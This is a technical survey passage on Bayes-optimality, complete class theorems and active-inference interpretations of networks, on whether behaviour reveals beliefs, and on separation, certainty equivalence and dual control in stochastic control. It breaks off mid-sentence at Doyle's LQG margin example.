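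Buddy environments and dogmatic priors both depend on a single action having permanent consequences. This can't happen in an *ergodic* system, where the agent can always get back to any state. If the system is also fully observed and some policy earns the highest possible long-run average reward in every environment, that policy dominates every policy that earns less in any of them, so admissibility is a demanding requirement. But many real systems are not ergodic, because machines break and patients die. A designer can also restrict the environments by stating which actions are safe and which observations are reliable, but these assumptions have to come from knowledge of the system.

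### Using priors to bound the worst case

Priors can also help an agent that doesn't believe any of them. Let the regret of a policy in an environment be its risk minus the lowest risk that any policy achieves there. This subtracts a constant from every policy's risk in that environment, so it does not change which policies are admissible or which are optimal for a given prior. In a finite problem with randomised policies,

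min over policies of the largest regret = max over priors of the smallest average regret.

This is a form of von Neumann's minimax theorem. The tiger problem with three decisions shows how to use it. The highest possible payoff is 10 wherever the tiger is. Under an even prior, the best policy opens a door only after two sounds that agree, and its expected payoff is 2.72, so no policy has an average regret below 7.28 under this prior. A policy's largest regret is at least as high as its average, so no policy can keep its largest regret below 7.28. The best policy under the even prior has a regret of 7.28 in both environments, so its largest regret is as small as possible. The even prior is only a tool in the proof, and the conclusion holds even if the agent has no opinion about where the tiger is.

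The equation also implies that if for every prior there is a policy with an average regret of at most B, then some single policy has a regret of at most B in every environment. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári proved a version of this theorem in 2019 for a wide class of repeated decisions with limited feedback. One application is the *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among k options and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. They showed that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, some policy keeps its expected regret over n rounds to at most √(2kn), even if an adversary sets the payoffs. Their proof doesn't construct this policy.

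## Does Bayes-optimal behaviour show that a system holds beliefs?

The prior in a complete class theorem is only a set of weights, but some neuroscientists treat it as the beliefs that a brain or network holds. Most of them work on *active inference*. In this theory, an organism has a *generative model*, a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they produce. The organism perceives and acts so as to make its observations as probable as possible under that model.

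### Priors in place of costs

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, replace the cost function of control theory with a prior. They start from the optimal policy δ* for an agent that can see the state. Under this policy, state s leads to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, δ*(s)). They then give the agent a prior belief that its states will change with exactly these probabilities. The agent infers its present state from its observations and takes the action most likely to produce the observations that the belief predicts. It therefore behaves as if it were minimising a cost, although no cost appears in its calculation. (The match is only reliable when the agent can infer its state well. In the tiger problem, an agent that could see the tiger would never listen, so a prior built from its policy gives no reason to listen either.)

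Friston and colleagues relate this exchange to the complete class theorem, which they take to say that any admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. They add that the pair need not be unique. However, their prior describes the path the agent will take, whereas the prior in the theorem describes an environment fixed before the agent acts.

They prefer priors because they consider explanations by reward circular, since optimal behaviour is defined as maximising value and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. The same complaint applies to a prior chosen to fit the behaviour. They answer that slower processes, such as learning and natural selection, shape the priors. This hypothesis about organisms needs its own evidence.

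Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, draw a broader conclusion. They infer from the theorem that any neural network that minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing *variational Bayesian inference*. In this method, an agent replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution Q over the hidden quantities z and adjusts Q to minimise the *variational free energy*

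F = E_Q[ln Q(z) − ln P(o, z)],

where o stands for the observations. F equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the exact posterior, minus ln P(o). The best possible Q is therefore the exact posterior. Isomura and colleagues propose that the network's cost is such a free energy, and that its internal states encode the posterior.

Clinical writers use the theorem to interpret symptoms. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (Parr, Rees and Friston, 2018) describes a "Bayes optimal pathology", in which a patient makes optimal inferences from priors that fit the world badly. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (Chamberlin, 2023) applies the idea to psychotherapy, where the therapist and client look for the belief that would make a symptom reasonable.

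### Which behaviour does the theorem cover?

Friston and colleagues restrict the theorem to admissible policies. Isomura and colleagues include this restriction when they state the theorem, but not when they apply it to networks. Chamberlin extends the theorem to any behaviour, and the review *Computational psychiatry* extends it to any pair of behaviour and reward function.

These broader versions are false if the loss and the observation probabilities are given. In the signal example, no prior makes reversing the signal Bayes-optimal. But with an even prior, reversing becomes Bayes-optimal if we suppose that the agent wants to be wrong or thinks the signal names the wrong state 80% of the time.

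If the observation probabilities can be chosen freely, the theorem excludes very little. Any deterministic policy whose every action is best in some state is Bayes-optimal for an agent who believes that each observation occurs only in a state where the policy's response is best. If the loss can also be chosen freely, every policy is Bayes-optimal, because a constant loss makes all policies equally good. A version of the theorem that covers all behaviour is therefore trivially true and gives no information about the system.

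This is a practical problem in psychiatry. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* accepts that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors and utilities, but holds that some behaviour undoubtedly comes from faulty inference, and suggests drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely examples. If such a set can always be found, finding one for a patient doesn't show whether the patient's inference is faulty.

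*Computational psychiatry* concedes that the theorem could seem to justify "just so" stories about people's choices. It replies that clinicians can use the fitted priors to characterise each patient. That could be useful if priors fitted to one task predict what the patient does in another, which researchers can test. Treatment could also provide evidence. Chamberlin reports that more than half of the clients in a sample lost their symptom immediately and lastingly when they found the assumption behind it. A controlled trial that confirmed this would be much better evidence of a belief than the theorem is, because it would show what happens when the belief changes.

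### From a network's cost to a posterior

The loss in the theorem, L(θ, a), depends on the environment θ and the action a. The cost function in Isomura and colleagues' general argument depends on the observations and the network's internal states, which include its activity and connection strengths, but not on θ.

Suppose we apply the theorem anyway and treat the internal state φ as the network's action. If the network only receives inputs and does not affect them, its risk in environment θ is

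R(θ, φ) = Σₒ p(o | θ) C(o, φ(o)),

where C is the network's cost. A network that minimises C for every input also minimises this sum for every θ. It is therefore Bayes-optimal for every prior, and the theorem gives no reason to attribute one prior to it instead of another. For example, a network with the cost (φ − o)² copies its input. If o is a thermometer reading, copying minimises this cost whether the room is probably hot or probably cold.

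If the network's outputs change its later inputs, minimising the cost at each step may not minimise the total cost. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the internal states in the direction that reduces the cost fastest, can also stop at a point that is better than nearby points but not the best overall. In either case, the network's policy may be dominated.

Variational inference adds a further gap. Isomura and colleagues use a Q that treats hidden states, actions and model parameters as independent, but in an exact posterior they often are not. In the earlier example of a repaired bearing, the operator did not know whether repairs work 90% or 50% of the time. After a quiet sound, the probability that the 90% model is right and the bearing is still worn is about 0.016. Multiplying the exact probabilities of these two events gives about 0.058. A policy calculated from an approximate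 posterior may still be good, but the complete class theorem does not guarantee that it is Bayes-optimal.

A system can follow an exactly Bayes-optimal policy without representing the prior. In the signal example, an agent can follow the signal with a single wire from the sensor to the actuator. This policy is Bayes-optimal for a wide range of priors, and the wire would be the same whether the prior probability of state 1 were 0.3 or 0.7.

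### A network with a matching POMDP

Isomura and colleagues recognise that the theorem does not specify the form of the generative model, so they derive a model for one class of networks without using the theorem. This result is much more informative than the general claim.

The class consists of networks with a middle layer, whose neurons also receive the layer's own earlier activity, and an output layer that determines the actions. Each neuron's activity settles at a *sigmoid* function of its total input u,

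sig(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ),

which rises from 0 to 1. Bayes's theorem has the same form when there are two states. Let o be 1 if the agent sees signal 2 and 0 if it sees signal 1, and let p and q be the probabilities of signal 2 in states 2 and 1. The logarithm of the posterior odds on state 2 is

ln(π₂/π₁) + o ln(p/q) + (1 − o) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is a constant plus a multiple of o. The sigmoid turns log odds into a probability, so the activity of a neuron with the right connection strength and threshold equals the posterior probability of state 2. With p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and an even prior, the neuron's total input is −1.39 + 2.77o, and its activity is 0.8 after signal 2 and 0.2 after signal 1.

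Isomura and colleagues extend this correspondence to the whole network:

| Part of the network | Counterpart in the POMDP |
|---|---|
| Sensory input | Observations |
| Middle-layer activity | Posterior probabilities of hidden states |
| Output-layer activity | Posterior probabilities of actions |
| Connection strengths | Learned observation, transition and action probabilities |
| Adjustable part of the thresholds | Logarithms of the priors over states and actions |
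| Chemical signal that modulates learning | Risk |

With these substitutions, the network's cost function equals the free energy, apart from a term that becomes negligible over long periods. The network learns by *Hebbian plasticity*, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. In the output layer, a delayed signal Γ between 0 and 1 multiplies this change by 1 − 2Γ. The network therefore strengthens the connections that produced recent actions if those actions turned out well (Γ below 0.5) and weakens them if the actions turned out badly (Γ above 0.5).

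The interpretation still depends on assumptions. The same neuron, with the same activity, could represent a prior of 0.68 on state 2 and a signal 2 that occurs 94% of the time in state 2 and 50% of the time in state 1. Isomura and colleagues' networks have separate connection strengths for p and q. Activity depends only on the difference between these strengths, but each strength has its own learning rule. Their claim to have found a unique model therefore relies on their assumption that activity and learning minimise the same cost function.

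They tested the theory on simulated mazes. The network received the 11 × 11 block of cells around it as input and selected one of 256 sequences of four moves. It had 20,000 time steps to reach the right-hand edge. Changing the output thresholds, which correspond to the prior over actions, changed its performance as predicted. With a higher prior for moving right, the network did better early in training but later remained biased towards that direction even when it approached a wall. The researchers also estimated these priors from the network's activity, and the estimates predicted well how it would learn in new mazes.

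These simulations show that the method can recover priors from a network in the assumed class. They don't show that brains belong to that class, which Isomura and colleagues propose to test with recordings of neural activity. The network in the mazes received the state of the surrounding cells without noise, so the task did not test its inference about hidden states. A prior for moving right is also a tendency to act in a certain way rather than a belief about the environment in the sense of the complete class theorem.

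Isomura and colleagues add that a network behaves optimally for a task only if its priors match the true ones, so an arbitrary network is typically suboptimal. A network with mismatched priors may perform Bayesian inference and still act badly, as in Bayes-optimal pathology.

### Priors and losses cannot be separated

Suppose a system really is Bayes-optimal and we know its observation probabilities. Its behaviour still doesn't determine its prior unless we also know its loss. Let c(θ) be any positive number for each environment. Divide the prior by c(θ) and multiply the loss by c(θ):

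π′(θ) = π(θ) / (Z c(θ)) and L′(θ, a) = c(θ) L(θ, a),

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Every policy's risk in θ is now c(θ) times as large, so its Bayes risk is

Σ_θ π′(θ) c(θ) R(θ, δ) = (1/Z) Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ).

All Bayes risks change by the same factor, so the same policies are optimal.

In the signal example, suppose that one agent considers the two states equally likely and assigns a loss of 1 to an error in state 1 and a loss of 3 to an error in state 2. A second agent gives the states odds of 1 to 3 and assigns a loss of 1 to every error. Both agents have the same optimal policy, so they take the same action after every observation, even though their beliefs always differ. After signal 1, for example, both take action 1, but the first agent gives state 2 a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it about 0.43.

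An observer who knows nothing about the loss can infer almost nothing about the prior from behaviour. Suppose a policy is optimal for a prior π that gives every environment θ positive probability. For any other such prior π′, multiplying the loss in each θ by π(θ)/π′(θ) gives a new loss for which the same policy is optimal under π′. The same holds for policies that act repeatedly, if the loss may depend on the fixed environment as well as on the present state.

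The difference between probabilities and losses can matter in the clinic. Suppose a person checks a door whenever the expected loss from not checking is greater than the effort of checking, which is equivalent to a loss of 1. A person who assigns a probability of 0.01 to the door being unlocked and a loss of 200 to a burglary will check it. So will a person whose probability is 0.2 and whose loss is 10. Evidence about how often the door is unlocked might help the second person, but the first person's probability may already be correct.

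An experimenter can try to fix the loss by paying for correct answers, but this determines the prior only if the money is worth the same to the participant in every state. Varying the strength of the signal can locate the point at which the participant switches actions, but that point depends only on the product of the prior odds and the ratio of the losses, so it can't separate the two.

### Attempts to break the tie

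In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested whether people's behaviour changes when one prior–cost pair is replaced by another with the same optimal policy. They call such pairs *metamers*. A person who has learned the right responses by trial and error has no reason to change them, but a person who works out responses from a learned prior and cost has to relearn both, and their behaviour may change while they do so.

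In the signal example, suppose an agent begins with even odds and losses of 1 and 3, and the experimenter switches to odds of 1 to 3 and equal losses. Following the signal is optimal before and after the switch. If the agent learns the new odds first, it temporarily combines the new odds of 1 to 3 with the old losses of 1 and 3. After signal 1, the expected losses of actions 1 and 2 are in the ratio 0.2 × 9 to 0.8 × 1, so the agent takes action 2. Once it has also learned the new losses, it follows the signal again.

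Sohn and Jazayeri found support for a Bayesian learning strategy in a task about timing intervals, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, in which the display rotates the visual feedback from a movement. Good performance in a task therefore does not by itself show that people use a prior and a cost to achieve it. A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because an agent that relearned the prior and the cost together would also show no change.

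Repeated decisions can also help to distinguish an unusual prior from unequal losses, if the loss is the same in every round. Suppose that a fair coin chooses the state anew before each round of the signal problem, and that the agent knows this for every round except the first. An unusual prior about the first state then affects only the first round, while unequal losses affect every round. But an agent that wrongly believes the coin is biased 1 to 3 in every round behaves exactly like an agent with losses of 1 and 3. The experimenter has to know either the agent's losses or its model of the coin to infer the other.

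*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the first of these routes, inferring an agent's rewards from its policy and a known model of the environment. Even then, the policy in a single environment does not fully determine the rewards, so researchers need the optimal policies for several environments.

### When can a system be read as solving a POMDP?

Some researchers have tried to define exactly when it is legitimate to attribute beliefs to a physical system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use an *interpretation map*, which assigns a probability distribution over hidden states to each internal state of the system. They impose two conditions:

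- When an input changes the system's internal state, the assigned distribution must change as Bayes's theorem requires.
- The system's actions must be optimal for the distributions assigned to it.

In the repeated version of the tiger problem, for example, it is best to listen until one side is two sounds ahead. If a machine plays this way by keeping count of the difference, we can assign it a probability of 0.5 for "tiger on the left" when the count is zero, about 0.85 when the left is one ahead, and about 0.97 when it is two ahead. Each sound changes these probabilities as Bayes's theorem requires, and the machine opens a door exactly when that is optimal.

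A machine that remembers only the last sound and opens a door when it hears the same side twice in a row has no interpretation for this POMDP. If it starts with even odds, the probability of "left" must be 0.15 after a first sound from the right, but 0.5 after a sound from the left followed by one from the right. The machine is in the same internal state in both cases, so no single probability fits. The only starting beliefs that avoid this conflict are complete certainty of "left" or of "right", and a machine with either belief should open a door at once instead of waiting for two matching sounds.

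These conditions are stricter than those of the complete class theorem because they apply to the system's internal states as well as its behaviour. But whether a system has an interpretation depends on the choice of POMDP. A machine that always listens has none in the tiger problem, but it has one in a similar problem where the sounds carry no information. Its internal state never changes, which is correct if it has nothing to learn.

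A related approach uses behaviour alone. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is about attributing goals and beliefs to random processes. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets a system's outward behaviour without reference to its internal state. On this account, the counting machine and a long table that lists an action for every history receive the same interpretations if they always act alike. This is reasonable if attributing a belief is a way to predict behaviour, but such an attribution cannot show how the system produces that behaviour.

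### World models from competence at many goals

A different kind of theorem starts from an agent's success in its actual environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts in a fully observed system with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. Goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and the *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's probability of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. (In this result, δ is a number between 0 and 1, not a policy.)

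The proof extracts the transition probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a repair works. We ask the agent to attempt the repair ten times and let it choose between two goals, that at most r of the repairs work or that more than r work. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action reveals which one the agent is pursuing.

If repairs work 70% of the time, the probability that at most six work is 0.35, and the probability that at most seven work is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" between r = 6 and r = 7. If repairs work 40% of the time, it switches between r = 3 and r = 4. An observer can therefore infer the approximate success rate from where the agent switches. An agent that doesn't respond to the difference in success rates will fail in one of the two environments. At r = 5, for instance, choosing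 "more than five" succeeds 85% of the time in the first environment and only 17% of the time in the second.

For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an optimal agent with goals of depth 101 and P = 0.7, the error bound is about 0.065. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes able to achieve deeper goals.

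Richens and colleagues contrast their result with theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. One could attribute beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, but such an agent needn't have learned anything about its environment. Nor does an agent need to have learned anything for the complete class theorem to apply, since the theorem's prior can be badly wrong about the actual environment. Richens and colleagues can recover the actual transition probabilities because they assume much more, namely that the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals.

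Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next state, its policy can't be used to derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action makes an outcome most likely, but not how likely that outcome is. They also criticise the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which many take to show that every good controller contains a model of the system it controls. On their reading, the theorem shows only that a certain kind of optimal controller is deterministic, and a controller that always takes the same action is also deterministic.

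In the experiments, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from random sequences of actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average when the agent performed well on average, and the error fell with depth at about the rate in the theorem.

Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to this case and to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could choose between the two options by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. With δ = 0.1, 100 attempts and P = 0.7, the error bound is about 0.07.

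The extension holds even if all hidden states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. An agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then acts at random until the required transitions have occurred. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying system. The result might also fail if success counted for less the longer it took. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary controller, which has one task and receives only sensor readings, must contain a model of what it cannot observe.

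Whether these results show that an agent has beliefs depends partly on definitions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" to mean many different things, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan or knows them in any deeper sense. A large enough table of goals, histories and actions would also satisfy their theorem.

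Researchers examine a network's internal activity to find out whether the network represents hidden states and uses the representation. They train a *probe*, a separate program that predicts a state of the environment from that activity. They then alter the activity and check whether the network acts as if the environment had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that training the probe on labelled examples can make it unclear whether the model of the environment is in the network, in the probe or in the two together.

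## Can estimation and control be designed separately?

Behaviour alone rarely shows that a system holds beliefs, but engineers often build something like a belief into a controller on purpose. An estimator turns noisy readings into an estimate of the system's state, and a control law turns that estimate into an action. Three different claims can support this division:

- *Sufficiency of the belief state*: an optimal policy needs nothing from the history except the belief state.
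- *Separation*: an estimator can reduce the history to a single best estimate without regard to the cost, and an optimal controller needs only that estimate.
- *Certainty equivalence*: the optimal controller treats the estimate as if it were the true state.

The belief state is sufficient in every POMDP if the agent remembers its history, as the Bellman equation showed. (This can fail when controllers do not share their memories, as in a problem by Hans Witsenhausen.) The belief update does not depend on the costs, so a designer can build an estimator that outputs the whole belief state before knowing the controller's objective.

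A single best estimate of the state may not be enough to choose the right action. In the tiger problem with three decisions, the most probable location is "left" after either one or two sounds from the left, but the agent should open a door only after the second. The penalties also affect what the estimator has to report. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 10 points instead of 100, the agent should open a door after one sound.

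Certainty equivalence does even worse here. An agent that treats its estimate as the truth has no reason to listen, so it opens a door at once, and its expected payoff under an even prior is −45.

### Linear systems with Gaussian noise

All three claims hold for *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) problems, in which the system is linear with known parameters, the noise is normally distributed and the cost is quadratic. Suppose x is the deviation of a temperature from its target, u is the heating input and o is a sensor reading:

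x′ = ax + bu + v, o′ = x′ + w, cost per step qx² + ru²

Here v and w are independent noises with variances V and W. The *Kalman filter* computes the mean of the belief state, x̂. It first predicts the next state as ax̂ + bu, and then moves the prediction towards the new reading by a fraction k of the difference:

x̂′ = ax̂ + bu + k(o′ − ax̂ − bu)

Subtracting this from x′ gives the next estimation error in terms of the present one, e = x − x̂:

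e′ = (1 − k)(ae + v) − kw

The input u cancels because it moves the true state and the estimate by the same amount. The choice of input therefore cannot affect the estimate's accuracy.

This is why certainty equivalence holds. Let P be the variance of the error. At the last decision, the expected cost that depends on the next state and the input is

ru² + q(ax̂ + bu)² + qa²P + qV.

Uncertainty about the state adds qa²P to the cost, but this term does not contain u. The best input is therefore the one that would be best if x equalled x̂. At earlier decisions the future cost also includes later error variances, but the inputs do not affect those either, so the same argument applies at every step back to the first. The optimal control is u = −Kx̂, with the same K as for a controller that sees the state.

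If a, b, q, r, V and W are all 1, then over a long horizon k and K both settle at about 0.618. If heating becomes four times as expensive (r = 4), K falls to about 0.39 and k stays the same. If the sensor's noise variance quadruples instead, k falls to 0.39 and K stays the same. So one engineer can tune the filter to the noise while another tunes the control law to the cost.

*Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) notes that separation still holds in linear systems with linear sensors when the noise is not Gaussian, although the best estimator is then no longer linear. *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) reports that the theory has also worked in paper machines, indoor climate control and autopilots for supertankers, where models fitted to plant experiments predicted the controllers' performance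 very accurately.

### The dual effect

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out in 1960 and 1961 that a control input can both steer a system and reveal something about it. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) say that a control has a *dual effect* if it affects both the state and the uncertainty about it. A policy can then be *actively adaptive*, choosing some inputs for what they will reveal. A *passively adaptive* policy also learns from its observations, but never chooses inputs in order to learn.

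Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem states that, for systems with linear dynamics and any kind of sensor, certainty equivalence holds for all quadratic costs if and only if the inputs do not affect the covariance of the estimation error. Derpich and Yüksel show with a counterexample that the "only if" part is wrong. In their example, the state starts with mean zero, and the controller acts once before observing anything, then observes only the sign of the next state. The sign is most informative when the next state is equally likely to be positive or negative, which requires an input of zero. If the next state has variance 2, an input of zero leaves an error variance of about 0.73, while a very large input leaves it near 2. The input therefore has a dual effect. Certainty equivalence is still optimal, because the state estimate is zero and so the certainty-equivalent input is also zero.

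Derpich and Yüksel show that a weaker condition still guarantees certainty equivalence. The error covariance need only be the same across a set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. One of their examples has a sensor that is exact while the state is within certain limits and noisy outside them. A huge input would push the state into the noisy region, but the optimal controller never applies such an input, so its effect does not matter.

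In other systems the dual effect is decisive even when all parameters are known. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) compares optimal and certainty-equivalent controllers with open-loop ones, which fix all their inputs in advance. For example, if x′ = x + u + v and the sensor returns ux′ plus noise, an input of zero reveals nothing about the state. A certainty-equivalent controller whose estimate starts at zero applies no input and learns nothing, so its estimate stays at zero. It does no better than an open-loop controller, and the expected square of x grows at every step. A controller that alternates between a test input and a correction keeps that expectation bounded.

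*Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) finds that when a sensor has to encode its measurements to send them over a network, certainty-equivalent control laws can be optimal even where designing the encoder and controller separately may not be.

### A system with an unknown gain

An unknown parameter creates a dual effect in a very simple system. Let

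y′ = y + bu + noise,

where the controller sees y exactly and wants to keep it near zero, the noise has variance 1, and the gain b is unknown. The controller's belief about b is normal with mean m and variance P. A certainty-equivalent controller treats m as the true gain and chooses

u = −y/m.

The expected square of the next output, however, is

E[y′²] = (y + mu)² + Pu² + 1.

The term Pu² is the cost of acting through an uncertain gain. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the *cautious* control,

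u = −my/(m² + P).

With y = 1, m = 0.5 and P = 1, the certainty-equivalent input is −2 and the cautious input is −0.4. The expected square of the next output is 5 with the certainty-equivalent input, 1.8 with the cautious input and 2 with no input. Treating the estimate as the truth is therefore much worse here than doing nothing.

But large inputs teach the controller more. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a similar model in which an input changes the variance of the unknown gain from P to

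P′ = P/(1 + Pu²).

By the same formula, an input of −2 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.2, an input of −0.4 reduces it to 0.86, and an input of zero leaves it unchanged.

A cautious controller can therefore switch itself off. If m is 0.05 and P is 1, its input is about −0.05, which reduces the variance by only 0.25%. If m is exactly zero, its input is zero, so m and P never change and the input stays at zero. When the gain drifts over time, P grows while the controller is idle, which makes it even more cautious. Åström calls this the *turn-off effect* and describes controllers whose output stays at zero for long periods. A certainty-equivalent controller has the opposite fault, because its input, −y/m, becomes very large when m is close to zero.

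### The dual controller

The Bayes-optimal policy for the whole horizon weighs the immediate cost of an input against the value of what it reveals. Suppose there are two steps left and the cost is y′² + y″². The last input should be cautious, because nothing learned from it can be used later. After observing y′, the controller can then achieve an expected final square of

1 + y′²P′/(m′² + P′),

where m′ and P′ describe its updated belief. The first input affects y′, m′ and P′, and the average of this expression over the possible observations has no simple formula. Numerical integration for y = 1, m = 0.5 and P = 1 gives the following values, with a cautious second input in every row:

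| First input | Expected y′² | Expected y″² | Total | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 4.60 | 1.00 |
| −0.4 (cautious) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 4.38 | 0.86 |
| −0.7 (close to optimal) | 1.91 | 2.37 | 4.28 | 0.67 |
| −2 (certainty-equivalent) | 5.00 | 1.96 | 6.96 | 0.20 |

The optimal controller accepts a slightly worse first output in exchange for a better second one. It does only slightly better than a cautious controller here because it can use the information only once. A more accurate estimate is worth more when more steps remain. In the simulations Åström describes, dual controllers avoided both the turn-off effect and the very large inputs of certainty equivalence.

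Learning has no value if it does not change the expected future cost, and Wang and colleagues work out when this happens in their model. If J(m, P) is the future cost for a given belief, the input's effect on the variance is irrelevant exactly when J satisfies a heat equation,

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

For example, J = m² + P satisfies the equation. Information moves m at random and reduces P, and on average m² rises by as much as P falls. But if the controller has to match its input to the unknown parameter, with squared error as the cost, its expected cost at the last step is J = P. This does not satisfy the equation, so at the previous step it is worth accepting a higher immediate cost to learn about the parameter.

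Dual controllers can rarely be computed. A normal belief about one unknown gain takes two numbers, m and P, but a normal belief about ten parameters takes 65, ten for the means and 55 for the variances and covariances. A table with ten values for each number would have 10⁶⁵ entries, even without the state of the system. Åström thought a numerical solution feasible for one or at most two unknown parameters. In *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, Åström and Helmersson (1986) computed the dual control law for the system above and had numerical problems even there. For larger systems, engineers rely on approximations.

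### Two optimal parts can make a dominated policy

Where its conditions hold, the complete class theorem supplies a prior for each admissible policy as a whole. It does not imply that a designer can optimise an estimator and a control law separately and then combine them. In the unknown-gain example, m is the estimate of b with the smallest expected squared error, and −y/m is the best input for a controller that knows the gain is m. Yet over two steps, a policy that never acts dominates the policy that combines this estimate with this control law.

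Start again with y = 1, m = 0.5 and P = 1, so the first input is −2. After observing y′, the controller's estimate of the gain is

m′ = 0.5 − 0.4y′.

This is close to zero when y′ is close to 1.25, which can happen whatever the true gain is. The second input, −y′/m′, is then so large that the expected value of y″² is infinite for every b except zero. A controller that never acts has expected squares of 2 and 3, so its risk is 5 for every b. If b is zero, inputs have no effect, so both policies have a risk of 5.

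Capping the inputs makes the risk finite but does not guarantee that the policy is admissible. The certainty-equivalent controller, like the trader who decided afresh at each price, has no single prior behind all its decisions. At each step it treats its current estimate of b as certain, even though that estimate changes from one step to the next.

### When certainty equivalence is nearly enough

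Certainty-equivalent controllers have nevertheless worked well in industry on systems with unknown parameters. Åström lists paper mills, an ore crusher, a heat exchanger and a supertanker among the systems these controllers had controlled by 1975. Once the controller has collected enough informative data, P is small, and the cautious and certainty-equivalent inputs are almost the same.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) bounds how much the remaining error can degrade control. It considers a linear system with unknown parameters and a controller designed as if the parameter estimates were exact. If the estimates are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the controller's long-run average cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε², whether the controller sees the state or only noisy readings. For a robust controller,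 designed to tolerate any error up to ε, the bound on the excess cost was proportional to ε, which is worse for small errors but remains valid for larger ones.

The square appears because the cost is flat near its minimum. In the temperature example with a visible state and a, b, q, r and V all equal to 1, the best K is 0.618 and the average cost is 1.618. Raising K by 0.1 adds about 0.028 to the cost, and raising it by 0.05 adds only 0.007.

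The controller still has to obtain good estimates, and Mania and colleagues have it add random noise to its inputs for this purpose. Suppose the noise has variance s and the controller runs for T steps. Ignoring constants, the noise costs Ts. It produces estimates with a squared error of about 1/(sT), and acting on them for T steps costs about 1/s. The sum

Ts + 1/s

is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. The regret, here the total cost minus T times the lowest possible average cost, therefore grows roughly like √T, and the regret per step goes to zero. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no method achieves a better rate in general when the controller sees the state. Random noise is a crude substitute for the dual controller's carefully chosen inputs, but in these problems it is good enough over the long run. They leave open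 whether other kinds of problem are as forgiving or whether linear control is "a fluke".

Learning can be faster in systems where data collected under optimal control identify the optimal controller. While a controller uses u = −Kx, its data follow x′ = (a − bK)x + noise, so they determine a − bK but not a and b separately. With K = 0.618, the pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1.618, b = 2 both give 0.382, although the best K for the second pair is about 0.70. If inputs are not penalized (r = 0), however, the best K is a/b, which makes a − bK zero. A coefficient of zero in the data then confirms that K is right, even though a and b remain unknown. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) proves that certainty equivalence with a short initial period of exploration has an expected regret of order log²T in every system with this property. For a family that includes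 a system without it, the worst-case regret is at least of order √T.

Results for nonlinear systems are weaker. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, bound the loss from treating any chosen state estimate as the truth, provided the costs and dynamics are smooth in a suitable sense. The tiger problem is far from smooth, since it has two separate states and a loss of 100 for opening the wrong door.

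### An optimal controller with no safety margin

Even in an LQG problem, where separation is exact, the optimal controller may fail if the model is slightly wrong. In the standard linear-quadratic setting, an optimal controller that sees the whole state is guaranteed to keep the system stable if the actuator is anywhere from half as strong as the model assumes to arbitrarily stronger. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no margin for error, however small, is guaranteed when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

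Doyle's example has two state variables, and the controller sees only the first, with noise:

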